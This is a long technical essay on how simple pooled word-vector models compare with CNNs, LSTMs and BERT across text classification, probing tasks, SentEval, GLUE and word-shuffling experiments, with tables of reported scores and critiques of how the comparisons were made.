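A pooling model had the best score on every dataset except WikiQA. Shen and colleagues suggested that matching words between the two sentences is usually enough. An example in *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, a web page by the Stanford NLP Group, fits this. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", and a model can detect this by pairing "soccer" with "sport" and "males" with "men". Pairs like the dog and the cat, where only word order decides the answer, may be rare in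 SNLI.

The CNN and LSTM in this comparison were not very strong, though. Their SNLI scores of 82.1 and 80.6 are identical to those that *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* (2016) gives for a CNN that follows parse trees and for a plain LSTM. Shen and colleagues almost certainly copied them, though they did not mark them as copied. The Stanford NLP Group lists higher scores from 2017 for networks that, like the pooling models, turn each sentence into a vector separately. An LSTM that reads in both directions, with max-pooling over its states, got 84.5%, and a stack of several recurrent encoders got 86.0%. Max-pooling on bare word vectors therefore scored one to two points below the better recurrent models. It had about 120,000 parameters, while the LSTM with 84.5% had 40 million.

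The same list offers some support for the word-matching explanation. A 2016 model that compares the two sentences word by word, using attention and no recurrent or convolutional layers, reached 86.3% with 380,000 parameters. But word matching has limits. *A Fast Unified Model* reports results for test pairs in which only the second sentence contains "not". In one pair, a gymnast completes her floor exercise in the first sentence and cannot finish it in the second. The LSTM got 67% of these pairs right, and the three models that used parse trees each got more than 73%.

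The Quora scores have a similar history. *Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching for Natural Language Sentences* (Wang, Hamza and Florian, 2017) reported the same scores, 79.60% for a CNN and 82.58% for an LSTM. Both models classified each pair using only the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors, whereas the pooling models had a trained classifier. When Wang and colleagues replaced the cosine with a learned matching function and a trained layer, the CNN rose to 81.38% and the LSTM to 83.21%, slightly above the best pooling score of 83.03%. Some of pooling's lead on Quora therefore came from the step after the sentence vectors were built.

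### Short sentences and tagging

Pooling lost more often on short sentences. On the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Kim's CNN got 88.1% and concatenated pooling got 84.3%. On one-sentence film reviews, they got 81.5% and 78.2%. Pooling came much closer on two tasks that don't involve sentiment, trailing the CNN by 0.4 points at telling subjective sentences from objective ones and by 1.4 points at sorting questions by the type of answer expected.

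Shen and colleagues concluded that pooling works less well on short texts because they have fewer informative words and their word order matters more. Length probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since pooling did nearly as well on the questions, which average only ten words and are the shortest texts among the single-text tasks. The three large losses (the film reviews and both versions of the Treebank) were all on sentiment tasks.

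Earlier simple models had scored higher than the pooling models on these datasets. Wang and Manning's NBSVM had done about a point better on the film reviews in 2012, and a version of the deep averaging network had reached 85.7% on the two-class Treebank. Shen and colleagues noted that scores on such small datasets depended heavily on the technique used to prevent overfitting, and suggested developing techniques specific to pooling.

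The last two datasets involve tagging. CoNLL-2000 labels each word with its phrase type, such as noun phrase, and CoNLL-2003 labels whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or organization. Each word needs its own tag, so the simple model predicted the tag from that word's vector without pooling. A final layer called a conditional random field (CRF) then chose the most plausible sequence of tags. This model had an F1 of 90.34 on CoNLL-2000 and 86.28 on CoNLL-2003, against 94.46 and 90.10 for a bidirectional LSTM with a CRF. The LSTM took four to five times as long to train.

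These rival scores match those in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, by Huang, Xu and Yu (2015). The 90.10 on names relied on spelling features, such as capital letters, and on a gazetteer, a list of known names. Without the gazetteer the LSTM got 88.83, and with only words as input it got 84.74, below the simple model's 86.28. On phrase types, removing the extra features barely changed its score, which was 94.40 without them.

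Huang and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the network. On names, a CRF given only word features scored 77.41, and adding a bidirectional LSTM raised this to 84.74. On phrase types, the score rose from 85.34 to 94.40. A word's tag often depends on its neighbors ("Washington" can be a person or a city), so it makes sense that a network that can use them does much better.

### The shuffle test

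Shen and colleagues also ran a shuffle test on an LSTM, scrambling the training texts and leaving the test texts in their normal order.

| Dataset | Trained on normal text | Trained on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 72.78 | 72.89 |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 95.11 | 93.49 |
| SNLI | 78.02 | 77.68 |

Shuffling the words made no real difference on Yahoo or SNLI. On Yelp it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which increased the number of errors by a third. The shuffled LSTM's 93.49% is very close to average pooling's 93.59%, as one would expect if the LSTM's main advantage over pooling is that it uses word order.

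The LSTM misclassified some reviews only when it was trained on text with shuffled words. One praises the friendly staff and the nice selection, then adds "Food is just okay, not great". Most of its opinion words are positive, but phrases such as "not great" make the review negative. Another is favorable but describes a store as "small" and its goods as "difficult to find". Because these clues are only a few words long, Shen and colleagues proposed hierarchical pooling.

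The SNLI result is weaker evidence than the Yahoo result because this LSTM reached only 78.02%, well below the copied LSTM (80.6%) and the better one from 2017 (84.5%). An LSTM that had learned little from word order would lose little accuracy when that order was removed. On Yahoo, the LSTM came within a point of the best pooling model and the 29-layer CNN, so it is more reasonable to conclude that word order hardly matters for that task.

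### Where the learning happens

Shen and colleagues ran two further checks on whether text classification needs complex networks. The first used the linear classifier mentioned earlier, which lost almost no accuracy. It scored 73.18% on Yahoo and 93.66% on Yelp, roughly matching the 72.0% and 93.8% of fastText without bigrams, which is also linear and ignores word order.

The second was subspace training, which measures how much freedom a network needs. The program picks d random directions in the space of all the network's weights and lets training move the weights only along those directions:

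θ = θ₀ + P · t

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and t is the vector of d numbers that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives a good solution.

Shen and colleagues first restricted the training of every weight except the word vectors, which started from random values and could change freely. On AG News, max-pooling and a one-layer CNN both did about as well as with normal training, even at d = 0, when every weight above the word vectors stayed at its random starting value. The word vectors alone could adapt to whatever network was above them. This fits the linear classifier's results, which suggest that in topic classification, most of what a model learns is which words go with which class.

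They then froze the GloVe vectors and restricted the other parameters. Pooling was clearly more accurate than the CNN at low values of d, but on Yelp reviews the CNN overtook it once d was large. Shen and colleagues took the low-d results as a reason to prefer simple models. Their argument works for AG News, where the two models end up about equal, but not for Yelp, where the CNN's extra weights made it more accurate at large d. Even on AG News, the 80% accuracy they counted as a "good solution" is more than 12 points below what pooling can reach.

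Pooling led by the most when labeled data was scarce. Trained on 0.1% of the Yahoo training set, about 1,400 texts, it classified 56.10% of the test texts correctly, compared with 42.37% for the LSTM and 25.32% for the CNN. Random guessing would get 10%. Pooling also led on SNLI when trained on small shares of the data. Shen and colleagues attributed the networks' weaker results to overfitting caused by excessive complexity.

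Part of the trouble may have been how the networks were trained. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) trained two kinds of LSTM on 5 to 1,000 texts per class. One was an ordinary classifier. The other learned to predict the words of a text given its class, then chose the class that made the text most probable. With so few texts, the second kind won in almost all cases on five of six datasets. Kim's CNN also beat pooling on film reviews with only about 10,000 labeled sentences, so a small training set alone isn't a reason to expect pooling to win.

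### Stronger rivals for the long documents

Shen and colleagues did not run the rival models in their long-document table themselves, and marked those scores as copied. The sources had followed different procedures. For example, Zhang and colleagues reported results for their LSTM and word CNNs without any model selection, while Shen and colleagues tuned the pooling models separately for each dataset.

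The effect is easy to see on Yahoo. Concatenated pooling beats the copied LSTM score of 70.84% by 2.69 points, but it beats the LSTM that Shen and colleagues trained for the shuffle test by only 0.75. A year earlier, Yogatama and colleagues had reached 73.7%, slightly more than the best pooling score, with an ordinary LSTM classifier that used vectors of only 100 dimensions and averaged the LSTM's states. The best and worst of these three LSTM scores differ by almost three points, which is more than pooling's lead over the worst.

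CNNs had improved as well. Johnson and Zhang (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, tested a network that used one convolutional layer over windows of three or five words and no pre-trained vectors. The table compares this network and the LSTM of Yogatama and colleagues with the best pooling variant on each dataset.

| Dataset | Best pooling variant | LSTM copied from 2015 | LSTM of 2017 | One-layer CNN of 2016 |
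|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 73.53 | 70.84 | 73.7 | 73.94 |
| AG News | 92.66 | 86.06 | 92.1 | 93.05 |
| DBpedia | 98.57 | 98.55 | 98.7 | 98.88 |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 95.81 | 94.74 | 92.6 | 96.56 |
| Yelp, stars | 63.79 | 58.17 | 59.6 | 65.79 |

The one-layer CNN beat every pooling variant on all five datasets, by less than a point on four of them and by two points on star ratings. These margins are measured against the best of four pooling variants, chosen after the fact, which favors pooling. The newer LSTM was no better than pooling overall and did badly on Yelp, so the CNN is the most important model missing from the comparison.

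Johnson and Zhang raised their Yahoo score to 75.15% by adding vectors for whole windows of words, which they learned from the same training texts without using the labels. Conneau and colleagues had listed 75.8% on Yahoo for a network that applies attention first to words and then to sentences. Shen and colleagues include neither result in their table. Pooling was one and a half to two points behind the best networks of 2016 on Yahoo, and nearly four points behind on Yelp stars, where Johnson and Zhang's larger model got 67.61%.

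In the 2015 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, bag-of-means trailed the LSTM and the word CNNs by about ten points on Yahoo. Shen and colleagues showed that the networks' ability to use word order did not explain this gap, because average pooling, which also ignores word order, beat those networks by more than two points. On AG News, average pooling scored 91.71%, against 83.09% for bag-of-means.

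*Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the same work, had already reported that counting the 5,000 most frequent words consistently beat counting 5,000 clusters of word2vec vectors. Comparison with the weak word2vec baseline made the networks of 2015 look better than they were.

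## 2018: Conneau and colleagues test what averaged word vectors contain

Shen and colleagues thought pooling did well because most tasks need little more than the right words. Scores on Yahoo or SNLI support this only indirectly, because a classifier can reach the right label from many different clues. In the same year, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested more directly which properties of a sentence a classifier can recover from its vector, in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. The title comes from the computer scientist Ray Mooney's quip that nobody can cram the meaning of a whole sentence into one vector.

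Conneau and colleagues used probing tasks, each of which tests a sentence vector for one property of the sentence, such as the tense of its main verb. The encoder, meaning any method that turns a sentence into a vector, stays fixed while a small classifier learns to predict the property from the vector alone. If the classifier succeeds, the vector contains the property in a usable form. If it fails, the information is either missing or too tangled for that classifier to extract. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, had already used this method to test for a sentence's length, its words and their order.

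### Ten properties of a sentence

Conneau and colleagues built ten tasks from sentences of 5 to 28 words taken from a collection of books. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Chance here means the score from always guessing the most common class.

| Task | What the classifier must predict | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length ranges the sentence falls into | 20.0 |
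| Word content | Which one of 1,000 given words occurs in it | 0.5 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighboring words have changed places | 50.0 |
| Tree depth | How many levels its grammatical tree has, from 5 to 12 | 17.9 |
| Top constituents | Which of 20 patterns its main phrases follow | 5.0 |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is in the present or the past | 50.0 |
| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 50.0 |
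| Object number | Whether the main direct object is singular or plural | 50.0 |
| Odd word out | Whether another noun or verb has replaced one at random | 50.0 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether its two joined clauses have changed places | 50.0 |

The bigram shift task alters sentences by swapping two adjacent words, as in "What you are doing out there?" The coordination inversion task swaps the clauses on either side of a conjunction, such as the "but" in "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". Both alterations keep every word, so the average of the word vectors stays the same.

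Conneau and colleagues tried to keep classifiers from using shortcuts. In the tense task, no verb form that determines the tense of a test sentence also determines the tense of a training sentence, so a classifier can't just memorize that "walked" means past. They also chose sentences for the tree-depth task so that long sentences would not automatically have deep trees.

### Encoders and baselines

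Three encoders started from the same 300-dimensional fastText word vectors, which stayed unchanged during training. Two were bidirectional LSTMs. BiLSTM-last used the final state as the sentence vector, while BiLSTM-max applied max-pooling to all the states. The third was a CNN with eight convolutional layers and max-pooling.

Conneau and colleagues trained each encoder on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German or Finnish. The other four were reproducing the input sentence, producing its grammatical tree, predicting the next sentence in a book (SkipThought), and natural language inference on SNLI and MultiNLI. The researchers also tested each encoder untrained, with random weights.

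The main simple baseline was the average of the fastText vectors. Conneau and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers on TF-IDF weights, using single words or words and bigrams. They estimated a ceiling for each task. For tasks whose labels came from an automatic parser, such as tense, the ceiling was the share of 200 sentences that the parser had analyzed correctly. For the three tasks with altered sentences, it was the accuracy of a majority vote among human judges.

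### Results on the probing tasks

The table gives accuracy in percent. The three BiLSTM columns all use max-pooling.

| Task | Naive Bayes, single words | Averaged embeddings | BiLSTM, untrained | BiLSTM, inference | BiLSTM, German translation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Word content | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 56.0 | 100 |
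| Bigram shift | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 41.6 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Odd word out | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
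| Coordination inversion | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

Averaged embeddings preserve the words of a sentence better than any of the BiLSTMs and CNNs, trained or not. They also do well on tense and number. They score close to chance on bigram shift and coordination inversion because averaging discards word order.

Conneau and colleagues concluded that proper encoders clearly outperform averaged word vectors. This is true of the BiLSTM trained on German translation, which beats averaging on every task except word content. It is less clear for the BiLSTM trained on natural language inference, which is worse than averaging on tense and subject number and only half a point better on object number.

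On bigram shift, naive Bayes with bigrams scored 63.8%, 1.3 points below the inference-trained BiLSTM. Swapping two adjacent words can create rare word pairs, as when "what are you" becomes "what you are". Bigram counts include these pairs, so even a crude record of local order helps a good deal.

The ceilings are rough estimates. Averaged embeddings beat the ceiling on tense by four points, but an estimate from 200 sentences can easily be off by that much. A classifier can also score above a ceiling by learning to repeat the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues suspected that this happened with the encoders trained to produce grammatical trees, which had learned from the same parser and scored above the ceiling on several tasks.

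### Why an average contains tense and number

Averaged word vectors predicted the tense of the main verb with 89.1% accuracy, even though averaging doesn't record which verb belongs to the main clause. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy of ordinary language. Most verbs in a sentence have the same tense, and word vectors contain a word's tense, so the average shows the majority tense. In 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb was in the majority tense.

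The same was true of subject number in 75.9% of the test sentences and of object number in 78.7%. But averaged embeddings got 82.1% on subject number, more than a classifier that always followed the majority would get. Verbs probably helped, because "was" or "were" often shows the subject's number.

In a workshop paper later that year, *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, Bacon and Regier (2018) noted that the redundancy also weakens the evidence for recurrent networks. A network that had only learned to follow the majority tense would do well on this test set without finding the main clause. They therefore looked at words whose tense conflicts with the main verb, like "won" in "we know who won".

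They built bag-of-words models for English, Spanish, French and Italian, and reported detailed results for the most accurate version, which summed the word vectors instead of averaging them. In all four languages, the error rate tended to rise with the number of conflicting words. They planned to run the same test on recurrent networks but had no results yet, so their paper doesn't show whether those networks handle such sentences better.

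Sentence length seems an odd thing for an average to contain, since dividing by the number of words ought to remove it. Adi and colleagues found the explanation in the size of the vector. If word vectors have K dimensions that vary independently around zero with variance σ², the average z of L of them has an expected squared length of

E‖z‖² = K · σ² / L

Positive and negative values cancel out more completely in longer sentences, so a sentence with four times as many words typically has an average vector half as long. When Adi and colleagues replaced all the words with random ones, a classifier's accuracy at predicting sentence length fell only slightly.

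The results of Conneau and colleagues fit this explanation. A linear classifier can't compute the length of a vector, and averaged embeddings scored only 54.8% on sentence length with a linear classifier. Adding a hidden layer raised that score by almost 12 points, but raised the score on tense by only 1.3 points.

Adi and colleagues also gave a classifier the averaged vector and two words from the sentence, and asked which word came first. It was right about 70% of the time, although averaging discards word order. Most of this accuracy was possible because some English words usually come before others. Without the sentence vector, the classifier did only about three points worse, and on scrambled sentences its accuracy fell to chance.

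### The same tasks in 2026

Researchers still use these tasks. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applies them to the layers of large language models. In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) ran eight of the ten tasks on averaged GloVe vectors and a range of newer models. On the seven tasks other than word content, averaged GloVe had a mean accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 64.5% for SimCSE and 65.3% for a recent version of SBERT, both modern sentence encoders.

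Those two are Transformers trained to produce similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings, which gives little reward for keeping grammatical detail. The tie is therefore weak evidence of how useful they are, but it shows how much grammar an average of word vectors contains by comparison.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also averaged word vectors from two Transformers, and got 75.9% with RoBERTa and 76.2% with Llama. These averages are not bag-of-words models, because self-attention builds each word's vector using other words in the sentence. On coordination inversion, averaged Llama vectors scored 74.9% and averaged GloVe vectors 54.7%.

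### Averages on practical tasks

Conneau and colleagues then used the SentEval toolkit (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) to test the same encoders on downstream tasks, which are practical tasks such as sentiment classification. Researchers had been testing sentence vectors with their own preprocessing, classifiers and settings, and even minor differences in these can change the results on small datasets. SentEval standardizes all three, and the user supplies only a program that turns sentences into vectors. For a sentence pair with vectors u and v, the SentEval classifier receives both vectors, their absolute difference |u − v| and their elementwise product.

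The toolkit grew out of *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), which introduced InferSent, a BiLSTM with max-pooling trained on inference. The table below gives accuracy in percent. The second row comes from Conneau and Kiela and the others from Conneau and colleagues. MR contains one-sentence film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and SST-2 is the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank. TREC sorts questions by the type of answer expected, and SICK-E is an inference task.

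| Sentence vector | MR | CR | SST-2 | TREC | SICK-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings, linear classifier | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Averaged embeddings, hidden layer | 78.0 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 75.6 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| BiLSTM-max, German translation | 77.7 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 88.2 | 81.0 |
| BiLSTM-max, inference | 79.2 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
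| Encoder trained on several tasks | 82.4 | 88.6 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 87.4 |

Averaged embeddings beat every translation-trained encoder on MR and SST-2, including the ones that had done much better on the probing tasks. The inference-trained BiLSTM beat averaged embeddings by only about a point on each dataset, and on SST-2 averaged embeddings came out ahead when given a classifier with a hidden layer. On MR, NBSVM had scored slightly higher than both in 2012.

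Trained encoders had a clearer advantage elsewhere. The inference-trained BiLSTM beat the average by more than six points on product reviews. On SICK-E, it beat the average with a linear classifier by 5.6 points and the average with a hidden layer by 4.3 points, but it had been trained on about a million sentence pairs from the same kind of task. The encoder in the last row, which other researchers had trained on several tasks at once, beat both versions of the average on all five datasets, by more than eight points on TREC. Averaging was therefore a strong baseline in 2018 but no longer matched the best general-purpose encoders.

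### Word content and downstream scores

Conneau and colleagues ranked more than 40 sentence encoders on every probing task and every downstream task, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Encoders that did well on the word content task tended to do well on all the downstream tasks, and no other probing task was as consistently related to downstream performance. Encoders that did well on the sentence length task tended to do worse on most downstream tasks.

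The simplest explanation is that the downstream tasks mainly depend on knowing which words a sentence contains. The BiLSTM-max trained to produce grammatical trees got 95.1% on subject number and 89.6% on top constituents, far above the averaged embeddings, but only 10.3% on word content. On film reviews it got 65.2%, 13 points below the averaged embeddings. Sentence structure is of little use for judging a review if the classifier can't tell whether the review contains "dull" or "great".

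The correlation is only a tendency, though. The BiLSTM-max trained with SkipThought scored lower on word content than the one trained to translate into German (35.7% against 56.0%), yet slightly higher on MR and SST-2. A low word content score also doesn't prove that the vector lacks information about the words. The BiLSTM-max trained to reproduce its input scored 17.5%, although it needs that information to do so. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores the information in a form their classifier can't easily extract.

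Shen and colleagues' shuffle test on an LSTM had also suggested that word order matters little for Yahoo and SNLI, and researchers later ran similar tests on Transformers. In the slides for their conference talk, Conneau and colleagues asked whether the current downstream tasks were the right ones. Tasks on which word content predicts success are poorly suited to finding encoders that represent more than words.

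### Random encoders

Conneau and colleagues were struck by how well the untrained BiLSTM-max did. It beat averaged embeddings on nine of the ten probing tasks, and they concluded that its architecture must be intrinsically suited to representing sentences. It did worse than averaging on four of the five downstream tasks in the table above, but came within three points.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, examined such random encoders more systematically. They thought earlier comparisons had often been unfair, and they criticized Shen and colleagues for not running LSTMs with the same preprocessing and range of settings as the pooling models. They also objected to comparing a 300-dimensional average with 4,096-dimensional encoder vectors, because the classifier on top of the larger vector has many more trainable weights.

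They tested three encoders that produce 4,096 dimensions from GloVe vectors without any training:

- Random projection multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix and then pools the results. It ignores word order.
- The random LSTM is a BiLSTM with random weights.
- The echo state network is a simpler recurrent network, also with random weights, in which the influence of earlier words gradually fades.

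In each case, the only part that learned was a logistic regression on top.

| Sentence vector | MR | SST-2 | TREC | SICK-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings, 300 dimensions | 77.3 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| Random projection | 77.4 | 81.8 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Random LSTM | 77.2 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 78.1 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 83.1 |
| InferSent, retrained | 79.7 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
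| SkipThought | 79.4 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 79.5 |

Across ten downstream tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder, though it used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela also replaced the pre-trained GloVe vectors with random ones, which lowered the random encoders' average score by 5.4 points. Good word vectors therefore raised scores about three times as much as training the encoder did.

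Random projection was over seven points better than the plain average on TREC, although both ignore word order. Part of the reason may be max-pooling, which Wieting and Kiela tried along with averaging. If W is the random matrix, u the classifier's weights and z the averaged word vector, then

u · (W z) = (Wᵀ u) · z

so with average pooling, a linear classifier on the projected vector is equivalent to one on the original average. Any gain then has to come from easier training or from an optional step that sets negative values to zero. With max-pooling the two are no longer equivalent, and the projected vector can contain information that the average lacks.

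Training helped more on the probing tasks that depend on word order. On bigram shift, random projection scored 49.8%, the random LSTM 55.2% and SkipThought 69.4%. Wieting and Kiela concluded that trained encoders are better at capturing some subtler properties of sentences, but that this adds little to their scores on downstream tasks.

Wieting and Kiela's results also cast doubt on the scores Conneau and colleagues reported for their untrained BiLSTM-max, which were 70.6% on bigram shift and 73.3% on detecting a replaced word. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM, which also used max-pooling, scored 55.2% and 49.7%. Conneau and colleagues had found their 73.3% hard to explain, since knowing a word's position shouldn't help detect a replacement at a random place in the sentence.

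One possible cause is a flaw that Wieting and Kiela found in the original InferSent code. The code padded the shorter sentences in each batch with zeros to make them equally long, then included those zeros in max-pooling. If all of a padded sentence's real values in a dimension were negative, the result was zero. A sentence's vector therefore depended on which other sentences were in its batch.

SentEval sorts sentences by length before batching them, and the zeros were related to the labels. In MR, 91% of the affected sentences were positive reviews. After Wieting and Kiela corrected the padding and retrained InferSent, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7% on MR and from 86.3% to 83.4% on CR. They did not test whether the same flaw affected the probing scores of Conneau and colleagues, whose LSTMs also used different word vectors and were a different size.

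## 2017 to 2021: Attention, pre-training and the use of word order

Wieting and Kiela found that a recurrent encoder got most of its accuracy on practical tasks from its word vectors. Meanwhile, researchers were adding attention to nearly every kind of neural network for language. The learned attention weights seem to show how a classifier reached its answer. If "waste" gets most of the weight in a film review, for example, a reader might conclude that the word led the classifier to label the review negative.

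### Learned attention weights against equal ones

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. For one negative review, they found a very different set of weights that put more weight on "was" than on "waste" but left the network's output unchanged. Randomly rearranging the weights on the same review typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that standard attention weights don't explain predictions.

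Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, tested whether the classifier needs attention at all before asking whether attention explains its predictions. They trained the same bidirectional LSTM twice on six of Jain and Wallace's datasets, once with learned attention weights and once with equal ones. On four of the datasets they also replaced the LSTM with a small hidden layer that processes each word separately, and gave the classifier the weighted sum of the results.

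Each task has two classes. The medical tasks use hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient has diabetes and whether anemia is chronic or acute. The news task separates world from business stories, and the newsgroup task separates hockey from baseball. The scores are F1 on the positive class, times 100.

| Dataset | Average length | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | No LSTM, learned weights | No LSTM, equal weights |
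|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 77.5 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 40.4 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 93.8 | 89.9 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| IMDB | 179 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 19 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| AG News | 36 | 96.4 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 94.2 | 93.4 | not tested | not tested |

When the LSTM was kept, replacing the learned attention weights with equal weights lowered scores by less than a point on the two topic tasks and on one-sentence reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two topic tasks from their later experiments, because little can be learned about explanations from a layer that a task doesn't need.

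Only the last two columns are bag-of-words models, because there both the hidden layer and the learned weight depend only on the word itself. The states of an LSTM with equal weights still carry information about word order. The bag-of-words model with learned weights came within 1.4 points of the full network on both sentiment datasets. On IMDB and anemia it beat the LSTM with equal weights, so choosing the right words mattered more there than processing them in order.

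The score of 40.4 on diabetes is very low, since labeling every patient as diabetic would give 33. This is probably because a summary of nearly 2,000 words names the disease only a few times, and averaging over all the words gives those mentions little weight. Learned weights recovered most of the loss. The anemia scores look better than they are, because about 64% of the test patients are positive and always predicting positive would give 78.

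Attention matters more when a model has to relate two texts. Jain and Wallace noted that encoders without recurrence did about as well as the LSTM on classification but much worse on question answering. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reported that equal weights made little difference on IMDB but substantially lowered scores on SNLI and machine translation. In natural language inference, attention can pick out the words in one sentence that are relevant to the other. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) again compared learned and equal weights, this time in a bidirectional LSTM, and found that scores differed by at most one or two points.

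### GLUE and the lead of BERT

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, *GLUE*. Seven of the nine involve sentence pairs. They thought most tasks in SentEval were too close to sentiment analysis or nearly solved. Their simplest baseline, CBoW (continuous bag-of-words), was a classifier trained on the average of fixed GloVe vectors. They also trained a bidirectional LSTM with max-pooling.

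BERT, a Transformer pre-trained mainly by predicting words hidden from it, appeared later that year. The table's BERT column gives the scores of the larger version from *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model. The LSTM is the one Wang and colleagues trained separately on each task. Scores are accuracy unless the table names another measure, and all are multiplied by 100.

| Task | What the model must decide | CBoW | LSTM | BERT-large |
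|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.0 | 15.7 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | 80.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| MRPC (F1) | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 81.5 | 79.4 | 89.3 |
| QQP (F1) | Whether two Quora questions mean the same | 51.4 | 61.4 | 72.1 |
| STS-B (rank correlation) | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 58.7 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
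| MNLI, matched genres | Whether one sentence follows from another | 56.0 | 70.3 | 86.7 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 72.1 | 75.7 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another (small dataset) | 54.1 | 52.8 | 70.1 |

The Matthews correlation here is 0 for uninformed guessing and 100 for a perfect classifier, so CBoW did no better than guessing on grammar. The ninth task is to find what a pronoun refers to. No baseline beat always guessing the more common answer, and the BERT paper left that task out.

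The LSTM had no consistent advantage over CBoW. It scored lower on MRPC and RTE and less than four points higher on QNLI. Adding attention between the two sentences raised its MNLI accuracy by 3.9 points but left its average over all the tasks at 63.9. BERT beat CBoW on every task, by 60 points on CoLA and by 8 to 31 on the others. Its smallest lead was on MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so answering "same meaning" every time gives an F1 of about 81, almost exactly what CBoW got.

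CBoW was a weak bag-of-words baseline because its word vectors could not adapt to the task. Shen and colleagues had reached 68.2% on MNLI by max-pooling trained word vectors, 12 points more than CBoW, and the deep averaging network had reached 86.3% on SST-2. BERT led CBoW by 31 points on MNLI and 15 on SST-2, but it led these stronger models by about 18 and 9. Even these smaller leads are far larger than any CNN or LSTM had achieved over a well-tuned pooling model on these tasks.

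The Transformer design alone does not account for the lead. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained a BERT-type Transformer directly on the classification tasks, starting from random weights. It got 82.0% on SST-2 and 65.7% on MNLI, slightly below the best pooling models, so pre-training must have supplied most of the gain. A Transformer can learn from billions of words of text how word order affects meaning, but it can also learn which words tend to occur together.

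### Shuffled test sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how classifiers trained on normal text handle shuffled words. They fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on six two-class GLUE tasks. For each classifier, they kept only examples it had labeled correctly, with equal numbers from each class, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example and left any second sentence unchanged. In milder versions, they reordered runs of three words or swapped two nouns. The table gives accuracy after each change, averaged over the three classifiers.

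| Task | Words scrambled | Three-word runs scrambled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

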